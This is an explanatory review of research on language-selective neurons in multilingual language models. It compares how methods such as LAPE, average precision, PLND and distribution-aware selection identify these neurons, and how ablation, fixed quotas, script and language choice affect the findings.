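# Language-specific neurons and shared meaning in multilingual language models

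## Background: multilingual transformers and their neurons

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of today's large chatbots run on one. Researchers have found that a small share of these models' internal units, called neurons, respond mainly to one language, and switching them off can harm the model's performance in that language far more than in any other. The same models also represent meaning in a form that many languages share, so a sentence and its translation produce similar internal states, most strongly in the middle layers. These two findings look hard to reconcile, and how they fit together also bears on a practical problem. A model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language once its training covers too many, and one possible explanation is that the languages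 compete for the model's limited resources.

Researchers discovered the sharing first. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, studied a model that Google had trained on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages. The training data did not mark each page's language or pair sentences with their translations. They trained the model further on Urdu sentences whose words were labelled with their parts of speech. It then labelled Hindi words with 91% accuracy, although this further training included no labelled Hindi and the two languages use different scripts (Arabic for Urdu, Devanagari for Hindi). Transfer was weaker between some other languages, with 49% accuracy from English to Japanese, but it was not limited to one task. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found the same model competitive with the best published methods on five tasks covering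 39 languages.

A model that writes text also has to produce the right language, whatever its languages share internally. After "Le chat dort sur le", a good next word is "canapé", and "couch" is wrong even though it means the same thing. Models sometimes use the wrong language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Language-Specific Neurons* that Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English, tends to answer Chinese questions in English.

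### One French sentence through the network

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. Given the unfinished sentence "Le chat dort sur le" ("The cat is sleeping on the"), such a model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in the terms that most work on model internals now uses.

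The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running state that the token carries from layer to layer. Each layer then updates the stream twice, both times by addition:

x′ = x + attention(x and the earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

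Attention moves information between positions. At the final "le", each of the layer's attention heads gives the positions so far weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The stream at "le" then holds information about a cat, sleeping, and a preposition that needs a place after it. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at "le" into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. All the languages share one vocabulary, so "canapé" and "couch" both get scores. Because every block adds its output to the stream, the scores are, apart from some rescaling, a sum of contributions that researchers can trace to individual components, so it makes sense to study what a single neuron does.

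The neurons at issue sit in the feed-forward block. In the original transformer this block multiplied its input by one matrix, set negative results to zero, and multiplied by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate. They predicted missing text better, a success that Shazeer, offering no explanation, put down to "divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, went on to become the choice of model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. The gated block computes

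h = (act(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

where x is the vector entering the block, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and h is what the block adds to the stream. The function act is usually z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) multiplied out for each entry z, known as SiLU or Swish.

A feed-forward neuron is one entry of the vector inside the brackets. Comparing the residual stream with one column of W₁ gives a gate value, comparing it with the matching column of W₃ gives a second value, and the neuron's value is their product. This product scales one row of W₂, which is then added to the residual stream. Each neuron is in effect a pattern detector attached to a fixed vector. By this definition, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 352,000 neurons, roughly 11,000 in each of its 32 layers. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) lists 1.36 million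 neurons for the same model, too many to come from the feed-forward intermediate layer alone. Percentages of "neurons" from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

Tang and colleagues call a neuron active on a token when its gate value exceeds zero. This test suited the oldest blocks, where a neuron with a value below zero contributed nothing. SiLU instead gives small negative values for negative inputs, so a neuron counted as inactive still writes to the residual stream. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that, pooled across neurons and seven languages, the gate value is positive only about 25% of the time. The product of the gate value and the neuron's other value, which scales the neuron's output, is positive about half the time.

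Neurons may respond to things other than language. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, 2024) found neurons in Meta's OPT models that detect particular tokens or short sequences, and others that track position in the text. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never became active on a large and varied collection of text.

### Measuring damage

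Researchers judge a language model's predictions by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is the average, over its tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the NLL. Lower is better for both. Suppose a French text has two tokens, and some damage to the model cuts the probability of each to a quarter:

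- Intact model: probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, NLL = (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 nats, perplexity = 4.
- Damaged model: probabilities 1/8 and 1/32, NLL = (2.08 + 3.47)/2 = 2.77 nats, perplexity = 16.

A perplexity of 4 corresponds to an even guess among four tokens. A given rise in NLL always multiplies perplexity by the same factor, so a rise of 1.39 nats, which multiplies it by about four, would take a perplexity of 10 to 40. Some studies of neurons report changes in NLL and others report differences in perplexity. A perplexity increase of 12 is hard to interpret without the starting value.

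To test whether a model's French depends on a set of neurons, researchers ablate them. They override the neurons' values while the model runs, change nothing else, and measure the NLL or perplexity on French and on other languages. Tang and colleagues set the values to zero. This is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a component's neutral state. Researchers can instead use the neuron's average over some reference texts or its value on a single different text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses the average over the other languages, a method called mean-patching.

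The choice between setting a neuron to zero and mean-patching it can decide the result. For example, a neuron's gate value might be just below zero on English text and well above zero on all other languages. Setting it to zero barely changes it on English text, so the model's English is unharmed and the neuron looks irrelevant. Mean-patching instead gives it a value on English text that normally accompanies other languages. Negative gate values on English are not rare. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that between 63% and 72% of the English-selective neurons in its tests had a negative average on English text.

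Ferrando and colleagues also caution that zeroing can push a model outside the range of internal states it normally produces, in which case some of the damage comes from the abnormal state itself. They add that later components can compensate for a missing one, which hides damage. Comparison with random neurons partly addresses these problems. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), for instance, compares each targeted ablation with a matched random one.

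### Shared neurons came first

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) presented a general method for finding neurons that carry linguistic information in translation and language models, when work on individual neurons was more common in computer vision. For the next few years, most multilingual research was on encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence and fill in masked words but do not write text. Researchers mostly looked for what languages have in common.

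Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 entries of multilingual BERT's word vectors by how strongly each differed between grammatical classes, such as singular and plural words. For grammatical number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 entries, compared with 13 expected by chance. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, extended the comparison to 43 languages, 14 grammatical categories and three encoder models. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their 50 most informative entries, compared with about 6.5% expected by chance in a 768-entry vector. Depending on the model, between 40% and 74% of language pairs overlapped significantly for number, but at most 7% did for mood.

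Stańczak and colleagues found that the smaller of two related models seemed to share more neurons across languages than the larger, and conjectured that limited capacity forces a model to reuse them. This is an early form of the capacity argument. However, in their own results, significant overlap was more common in the larger model for number and part of speech, the two categories with the most language pairs.

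Both of these studies found correlations, whereas Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) tested causal effects in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have taken had the subject of the sentence been plural instead of singular, and measured how far the model's preference between verb forms shifted. In XGLM, a multilingual decoder, the neurons with the largest effects overlapped significantly across languages for every sentence structure tested. In multilingual BERT, they overlapped significantly only for some of the structures in which other words separate the subject and verb.

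"Neuron" meant something different in this literature. Antverg and Belinkov, like Stańczak and colleagues, used it for an entry of the vector that passes between layers, and the totals that Mueller and colleagues report are consistent with that meaning. No activation function acts on these entries individually, so there is less reason to expect one entry to represent something by itself than with a feed-forward neuron. The overlap figures are evidence that languages share something, but they are weak evidence about the units that researchers later ablated.

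*Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) noted earlier signs that multilingual BERT kept language-specific information alongside shared information. Pires and colleagues had tried to match sentences with their translations by comparing the model's internal vectors. Accuracy dropped in the last few layers, and they guessed that this was because predicting a missing word requires more information about the particular language. Kojima and colleagues later explained that they studied decoders because an encoder may only need to abstract away from its input, whereas a decoder has to recover the language by the time it generates text.

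### What it means for a neuron to belong to a language

As a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, those with little training text at first benefit from the others, but past some point overall performance falls. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called this the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to capacity dilution, meaning that fewer parameters are available per language.

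The dilution might happen in selective neurons. If each language has its own neurons, every new language leaves fewer for the rest, whereas a new language should need little extra capacity if it mostly uses shared components. Inferring that French uses up capacity because a model has French neurons requires three separate claims, which papers often conflate: that a neuron responds more strongly to French, that the model needs the neuron to process French, and that the neuron does nothing else.

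A neuron can respond strongly to one language and still have little effect on the model's predictions in that language. An early example comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), in which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of decoder models of different sizes. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the language of European Parliament texts from the activity of single neurons, and found neurons that were active on French and almost inactive otherwise. Fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The effect may be so small because many other neurons carry the same information. Such small effects are one reason later studies ablate hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Antverg and Belinkov had earlier found a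 similar gap with grammar. The neurons that best allowed a classifier to identify a grammatical property were often not the ones that changed the model's predictions when altered.

Exclusivity is even harder to establish. Zeroing the French neuron barely affected other kinds of text, which is encouraging. But the neuron also responded to French names in non-French text, and Gurnee and colleagues stress how difficult it is to rule out a rare further use that might appear only in a search through billions of tokens. If ablating a neuron harms French but not six other languages, those six can do without it, but French legal vocabulary, program code or facts about Paris might still depend on it. The capacity argument depends on exclusivity, because a neuron that French needs but that is also useful elsewhere is not capacity lost to the other languages.

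## Finding language-selective neurons from their activity

Ablation can only test neurons that researchers have already picked out, and a typical model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Three groups published methods for picking out language-selective ones in 2024. Tang and colleagues counted how often each neuron is active in each language. Kojima and colleagues tested how well a neuron's value identifies a language. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured how much a layer's output changes without the neuron. In September 2026, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared the full range of values that a neuron takes in each language, which corrects a weakness in the counting method. All four methods need only text sorted by language and a model whose internal values researchers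 can read.

### Counting how often a neuron is active

Tang and colleagues call their score language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For every neuron and every language k, they recorded the activation probability pₖ, which is the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron's gate value exceeds zero. The seven probabilities do not normally add up to one, so they divided each by the total and took the entropy of the result:

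qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₇ ln q₇)

The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln 7 (about 1.95 nats), if it is equally active in all seven.

Take a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and on 3% of the tokens in each of the other six languages. The probabilities add up to 0.78, so French has a share of 0.60/0.78 = 0.769 and each other language has 0.0385. French contributes 0.769 × 0.262 = 0.20 to the entropy, and the others together contribute 6 × 0.0385 × 3.258 = 0.75, for a total of 0.95 nats. Most of the score therefore comes from languages in which the neuron is hardly ever active. If it were active on 6% of their tokens instead of 3%, the score would rise to 1.33. Here are some other cases, again with seven languages:

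| Activity of the neuron | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|
| Equally active in all seven languages | 1.95 |
| Active on every token in six languages, never in French | 1.79 |
| Active on 60% of French tokens, 3% elsewhere | 0.95 |
| Active on 6% of French tokens, 0.3% elsewhere | 0.95 |
| Equally active in French and Spanish, never elsewhere | 0.69 |
| Active only in French | 0 |

Tang and colleagues treat neurons with low scores as language-specific. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish has a lower score than the one that responds mostly to French, so LAPE selects the French-Spanish neuron first. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages counts as specific to each of them if its score is low enough.

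Dividing by the total also discards information about how active the neuron is overall, which is why 60% and 3% give the same score as 6% and 0.3%. Tang and colleagues therefore select a neuron only if its activation probability in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. This threshold was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A qualifying neuron is assigned to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold.

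Tang and colleagues then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They describe this step as coming before the threshold, but *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which uses the same method, removes the weakly active neurons first. Tang and colleagues probably did too. They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the largest Llama 2, which is 1% of its 2.29 million neurons, so the threshold does not seem to have removed any afterwards.

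This order matters because the threshold is strict. With seven languages, between 5% of neurons (if each one that passes does so in all seven) and 35% (if each passes in only one) can pass it. The 1% of all neurons that are selected therefore make up about 3% to 20% of those that pass, so calling them "the lowest 1%" can make them sound much more unusual than they are.

A later variant by Zhang and colleagues, which *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses as a baseline, accounts for overall activity by subtracting λ times the neuron's highest activation probability from the score. λ is about 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron active on 60% of French tokens then scores 0.75, while the one active on 6% scores 0.93.

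Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with other measures. Selecting every neuron that is active on more than 95% of a language's tokens also picks up neurons that are active on almost everything. Taking the entropy of average activation values instead of probabilities accounts for how strongly a neuron responds, but with SiLU these averages can be negative, so they can't be treated as shares of a total. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each language and compared how much each parameter changed, which requires a training run per language. Ablating the neurons that LAPE selected did the best job of limiting the damage to the target language.

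### Treating each neuron as a classifier

Kojima and colleagues adapted a method that Cuadros and colleagues published in 2022 for finding neurons that respond to word-level concepts. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and ran the model on all 3,000. They averaged each neuron's value over the tokens in a text because they wanted neurons that respond consistently throughout it. The original method used the highest value on any token, which suits a concept that appears in one word.

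To find French neurons, they label the 500 French texts 1 and the other 2,500 texts 0, then rank all the texts by the neuron's average value. A good French neuron puts the French texts at the top. The score is the average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. In practice, this means going down the ranking, noting at each French text what share of the texts so far are French, and averaging these shares:

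AP = average over French texts of (French texts so far / all texts so far)

If only the first, second and fourth of six texts are French, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. A perfect French neuron scores 1, while one whose value is unrelated to language scores about 500/3,000, or 0.17.

Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision for each language and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest-scoring neurons for French have unusually low values on French text, so they also help distinguish it from other languages. LAPE misses many of these neurons. A neuron that is active on every language except French has a LAPE score of 1.79, close to the maximum, but would have almost the lowest possible average precision for French.

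The scale is asymmetrical, however. Even if all 500 French texts come last in the ranking, the average precision is about 0.09, so negatively related neurons fall between 0.09 and 0.17, while positively related ones range from 0.17 to 1. There is no obvious reason to take equal numbers from both ends, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the method for leaving it unclear how many neurons to take from each.

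Average precision also favours neurons that respond to a single language. If a neuron responds equally to French and Spanish, the French texts mix with the Spanish ones at the top of the ranking, and its average precision for French is only about 0.5. LAPE ranks such a neuron ahead of most French neurons. This difference may partly explain why Kojima and colleagues found less than 5% overlap between their neuron lists for different languages.

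They also searched more of the model than Tang and colleagues did. Their neuron count for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 exactly matches the total number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward block, so their lists can include attention units. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* later applied the same score to feed-forward neurons alone.

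### Removing a neuron and measuring the change

LAPE and average precision measure how a neuron responds to a language, without considering what the response does to the rest of the model. Zhao and colleagues addressed this with parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND). For each text c, they define the importance of a neuron N as the size of the change in its layer's output when they set its parameters to zero:

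Imp(N | c) = ‖layer output without N − layer output with N‖

Running the model again for every neuron would take too long, but for feed-forward neurons this is unnecessary. Removing a neuron with value z and output vector w (its row of W₂) changes the layer's output for one token by |z| × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For a text with T tokens, the importance is

Imp = ‖w‖ × √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_T²)

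A single matrix calculation gives this for all the neurons in a layer, which is why the name includes "parallel". A value of −2 counts as much as a value of 2, so negative values don't cancel positive ones. Longer texts produce larger scores because the sum has more terms.

PLND also covers attention, where Zhao and colleagues count each column of the query, key and value matrices as a neuron. Removing a value column changes the output directly, so the same calculation works. Query and key columns only affect the output through the attention weights. One query column and the matching key column contribute a product to each attention score. Zhao and colleagues subtract this product, apply the softmax again and measure how much the attention weights change:

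Imp ≈ ‖softmax((S − Δ)/√d) − softmax(S/√d)‖

Here S holds the original attention scores, Δ is the column's contribution, and d is the dimension that attention uses to scale its scores. This is an approximation, because the effect of a change in attention weights on the layer's output depends on what the attended positions contain. It also puts query and key columns on a different scale from feed-forward neurons, so the same importance threshold is not equivalent for both.

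PLND counts a neuron as French if its importance is at least ε on every French text in the corpus. Unlike the other three methods, it does not compare languages at this point, so a neuron that helps with punctuation in every language could appear on every language's list. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used a comparable rule as a baseline, selecting neurons whose values stayed above zero throughout every sentence in a language. The resulting sets were large and overlapped across languages.

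Zhao and colleagues checked their lists for overlap. Only 0.02% of the model's neurons were on every list, and leaving these neurons out of an ablation barely changed the results. This suggests that neurons used by every language had little effect on the results, but the check could miss a neuron that is important for most languages and falls just below the threshold on one text in one of them.

Requiring a neuron to be important on every text also makes the lists sensitive to the size of the corpus, since adding texts can only remove neurons. Zhao and colleagues used about 180,000 English texts from OSCAR, a collection of web pages, but 50,000 French and 20,000 Spanish ones. They chose these amounts to cover most of each language's vocabulary, but as a result English neurons had to be important on many more texts than Spanish neurons.

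PLND comes closer than LAPE or average precision to measuring whether the model needs a neuron, but it only captures the neuron's effect one layer ahead, and later layers may be unaffected by it or compensate for it.

### Comparing the full range of values

Suppose a neuron's gate value is usually near 2 on French tokens and near 1 on tokens in the other six languages, and never falls below zero. You could identify French from this neuron almost perfectly. But its activation probability is 100% in every language, so its LAPE score is 1.95, the same as for a neuron that does not distinguish between languages at all.

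*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids this by keeping the values themselves. It records each neuron's gate value on 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language and builds a histogram for each language. For every pair of languages k and m, it then calculates how much the two histograms overlap:

S(k, m) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the density of the value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the neuron's values have the same distribution in both languages and 0 if no value occurs in both. If the values near 2 and near 1 in the example follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, the overlap between French and each other language is about 0.01.

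The next step divides the seven languages into two groups, which can be done in 63 ways. For each split, the method finds the largest overlap between two languages on opposite sides, and it chooses the split where this overlap is smallest. In the example, this separates French from the other six languages, because any other split would separate languages with almost identical histograms. The method keeps the neuron if the largest overlap for the chosen split is at most a threshold τ, which was 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two bell curves of equal width overlap by 0.40 when their averages are about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

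A neuron is a single-language neuron if the smaller group contains one language, and a multi-language neuron otherwise. A neuron that responds similarly to French and Spanish but differently to the other languages is therefore a multi-language neuron, whereas LAPE would put it on both the French and the Spanish lists.

The paper shows four patterns among the single-language neurons it finds:

- The values are positive in the target language and negative in the others. LAPE can find these neurons too.
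- The values are negative in the target language and positive in the others. The LAPE score is then close to its maximum.
- The values are positive in all languages but differ in size in the target language. The LAPE score is again close to its maximum.
- The values are negative in all languages but differ in size in the target language. LAPE's activity threshold excludes these neurons, because they are rarely or never active.

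The difference is greatest for English, because so many English neurons have negative averages.

The paper describes earlier methods as relying mainly on whether a neuron is active. This is a fair criticism of LAPE but less so of average precision, which uses the actual activation values. Average precision can detect all four patterns when the target language is at one end of the range, but it fails when the target is in the middle. With 500 texts in each of six languages, a neuron whose values are lower for French than for two languages and higher than for the other three has an average precision of 0.19, barely above the 0.17 expected by chance. Distribution-aware selection would keep this neuron if the gaps were wide enough, although the label would depend on which gap was widest. The paper compares its method with LAPE and the variant by Zhang and colleagues but not with average precision,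 so it is unclear how much the new method improves on that of Kojima and colleagues.

The new method and LAPE select very different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons, but only 989 were on both lists. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because LAPE's list also includes neurons that several languages share. But the new method found only 654 multi-language neurons, so even if LAPE had selected all of them, nearly two thirds of LAPE's list would still be missing from the new method's results. In ablation tests, removing the neurons on both lists caused the most selective damage.

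Using anywhere from 50 to 800 histogram bins instead of 400 gives almost the same list of neurons, as do several other measures of overlap. Measures that also account for how far apart the values are, such as the Wasserstein distance, give a different list because they favour neurons with large values over neurons that separate languages cleanly. Allowing only two groups seems harmless, since just 50 of the 3,626 selected neurons could be split again under the same threshold.

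The method can also use the product that scales a neuron's output, instead of the gate value alone. LAPE works poorly with this product because it is positive about half the time in every language, so the entropy is close to its maximum for almost every neuron.

### Topic, script and the choice of languages

All of these methods compare collections of text, which may differ in more than language. Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia, whose French and Chinese editions are not translations of each other. A neuron that responds to French towns or to football could look like a French neuron because French articles mention these subjects more often. Distribution-aware selection has the same problem, since it also uses Wikipedia, and PLND's web pages are probably even more varied. This is less of a problem for Kojima and colleagues, who drew their texts in equal parts from PAWS-X and FLORES-200.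 Both collections contain translations of the same material, so the subjects should be similar across languages.

Matching texts by subject does not separate a language from its writing system. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* applied LAPE to the same sentences in their original script and in Latin letters. For Hindi, LAPE selected almost completely different neurons in the two scripts, although most should have been the same if they responded to Hindi as a language. Across languages, usually less than 30% of the neurons selected in at least one script were selected in both. The neurons selected for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those selected for English, so the models were not simply treating Latin letters as English. Even removing the accents and other marks from romanised Hindi changed most of the neurons selected.

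Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the lists much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap often exceeded 70%. This shows that LAPE does not produce a new list every time the text changes. The lists for the two scripts might also differ because the models had seen little romanised text and did not understand it, but larger models translated it reasonably well and still had separate lists. Tokenisation is harder to rule out, since changing the script necessarily changes the tokens.

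Script cannot explain everything that LAPE finds, because it also distinguishes French, Spanish and Indonesian, which all use Latin letters. Neurons for these languages may respond to common words or letter sequences. Grammar seems less likely to be the main factor, because word order matters little.

LAPE scores also depend on which languages researchers include, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and the effect can be large. A neuron that is active only in French and Spanish, and equally active in both, has a LAPE score of 0.69. If Spanish is not in the comparison, the score is zero and the neuron appears to be perfectly specific to French. Calling a neuron French therefore only means that it is specific to French relative to the other languages tested, which number five or six in most of this work.

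Distribution-aware selection has a similar problem because it always labels a neuron after the smaller group of languages. Five of its seven languages use the Latin alphabet, and the other two, Chinese and Japanese, share many characters. A neuron that responds to Latin letters would split the languages into a group of five and a group of two, and the method would label it a Chinese–Japanese neuron. If there were two Latin-script languages and five others, the method would label the same neuron as specific to the Latin-script languages. Similarly, an "English" neuron that has negative values on English and positive values on other languages could also be described as a neuron for every language except English.

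### Fixed quotas

LAPE keeps 1% of a model's neurons, however selective they are. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, it selected 4,587 neurons in both Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to handle many languages. The counts match because each model has about 459,000 neurons, so the match doesn't show that the models are equally specialised. For the same reason, LAPE can't be used as evidence that about 1% of a model's neurons are language-specific, since that percentage is set in advance.

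Kojima and colleagues selected 2,000 neurons for every language instead of a fixed percentage. That is 0.9% of the units they counted in the smallest XGLM model and 0.09% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also obtained 2,000 German neurons for BLOOM, whose official training data includes no German. They suggest that some German may have got into the data by accident, and BLOOM may have learned a little, but the method would have returned 2,000 neurons even if it had learned none.

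Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, provide a more extreme case. They applied LAPE to ParsBERT, an encoder trained only on Persian, using translations of the same sentences into eight other languages. The units they scored were entries of the vectors that pass between layers, not feed-forward neurons. LAPE assigned no units to English, French, German or Turkish, a few to Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and by far the most to Japanese. They suggest that this is because Japanese writing is so different from Persian and has little in common with the model's Persian vocabulary. From these counts alone, a reader might conclude that ParsBERT has a large component for processing Japanese, a language it was not trained on.

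PLND has no quota, but the number of neurons it finds depends on ε, which has no natural value. Distribution-aware selection sets τ at a percentile of the overlaps in each model, so it too will always find some neurons. An ablation test against random neurons can show that the selected list as a whole matters to the model, but not where the list should have ended, because ablating 500 important neurons and 4,000 irrelevant ones would also do more damage than ablating a random selection.

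Researchers could deal with this by shuffling the texts' language labels, recalculating the scores and keeping only neurons that score higher than any do with shuffled labels. None of the four methods includes this step. With 100 million tokens per language, it might not exclude many neurons, since even tiny differences would exceed chance. Distribution-aware selection offers a simpler solution, because an overlap of 0.40 means the same thing in every model. If researchers kept τ at 0.40 instead of resetting it each time, the number of neurons selected could differ between models and even be zero.

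## How many there are and in which layers

Researchers choose in advance what share of a model's neurons LAPE selects, usually 1%, so the total is weak evidence of how specialised the model is. Their distribution across layers and languages is more informative. The first studies found most of these neurons near the model's input and output, but later studies have mostly found them near the output.

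### Two peaks in the 2024 studies

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggested that the early layers convert different languages into a shared representation and the late layers convert it back into the words of one language. Kojima and colleagues found that the language-specific neurons they identified in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 were mostly in the first and last few layers, and proposed a similar explanation.

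Tang and colleagues' layer counts include a neuron once for every language list it is on. The counts add up to about 34,500, but LAPE selected only about 23,000 neurons, so the average neuron is on 1.5 lists. The early peak, in the first four layers, has 24% of the entries, mostly in the second layer, and the late peak, in the 33 layers from the 48th onwards, has 64%.

The position of the neurons depends partly on the language. The last four layers contain 29% of the neurons listed for Chinese and 24% of those for Japanese, but only 14% to 16% of those for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The neurons for French, Spanish and Indonesian have a broad peak around the 60th layer. One plausible reason is that Chinese and Japanese need characters that the other languages never use, and the model only has to choose characters at the end.

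### Later studies find mostly late neurons

*Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse. In Llama 3.1, most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. The other models showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, used a different score to compare English, Spanish, Chinese and program code in three small models trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning). For each neuron, they averaged the absolute size of the product that scales its output, then calculated what share of the total came from each of the four. They listed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each. Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, while English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly.

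The even spread of English neurons may result from the quota. In each of these models, at most 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for any of the four languages, yet the four lists together contain about 8% of all neurons. If few neurons are strongly specific to English, the English list has to include many that are barely specific to it, and those could be in any layer.

Zhao and colleagues found yet another pattern in an instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the number of language-specific neurons fell in the middle layers of attention but stayed roughly constant across the feed-forward blocks. They concluded that the model reasons in English using attention, while its feed-forward blocks retrieve knowledge in many languages. However, their detection method, PLND, does not compare languages, so a neuron that is useful for several languages can be counted as specific to each. This might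 hide a drop in the feed-forward blocks.

### What explains the disagreement

The models themselves seem to differ. The table below compares five base models (models without instruction tuning). Tang and colleagues counted language-specific neurons in Llama 2 and BLOOM, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* counted them in Llama 3.1 and SmolLM3. All the counts use LAPE, Wikipedia text and the same seven languages, except that Japanese is missing for BLOOM. If these neurons were spread evenly across the layers, about 12% would be in the first eighth of the layers and 25% in the last quarter.

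| Base model | Layers | In the first eighth | In the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 26% | 40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 25% | 44% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36 | 12% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 3% | 67% |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 0% | 97% |

The percentages for Llama 2 and BLOOM are shares of list entries, while the others are shares of neurons. This difference cannot explain the gap between the two Llama generations. Even if the early neurons in Llama 2 7B were shared as widely as the counts allow, at least 9% of its selected neurons would be in the first four layers, three times the share in Llama 3.1. SmolLM3 has a smaller early peak, with 12% of its selected neurons in the first five layers and only 2% in the next ten combined.

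The choice of method matters less for Llama 3.1. Distribution-aware selection puts 4% of its single-language neurons in the first four layers and 55% in the last four, compared with 3% and 35% for LAPE. Method could still explain the conflicting results for BLOOM. Tang and colleagues found almost no language-specific neurons in its first ten layers, whereas Kojima and colleagues found them in both the early and late layers of smaller BLOOM models. Kojima and colleagues' lists can include attention units and neurons with unusually low values for the language, so they may have found early units that LAPE cannot detect.

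The choice of languages to compare affects how many neurons are found for each language more than it affects which layers they are in. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE assigned 822 neurons to French when *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared seven languages, but only 269 when *Language Arithmetics* compared 21. The Spanish count fell from 619 to 298, while the Chinese count fell only from 715 to 681. The larger comparison included Italian and Portuguese, so a neuron that responds to Romance languages in general no longer looked specific to French or Spanish. Both studies selected 1% of neurons, so the larger comparison also spread that share over three times as many languages. Some of the change may come from differences in the texts and assignment rules the studies used. Both studies found the neurons mainly in the later layers.

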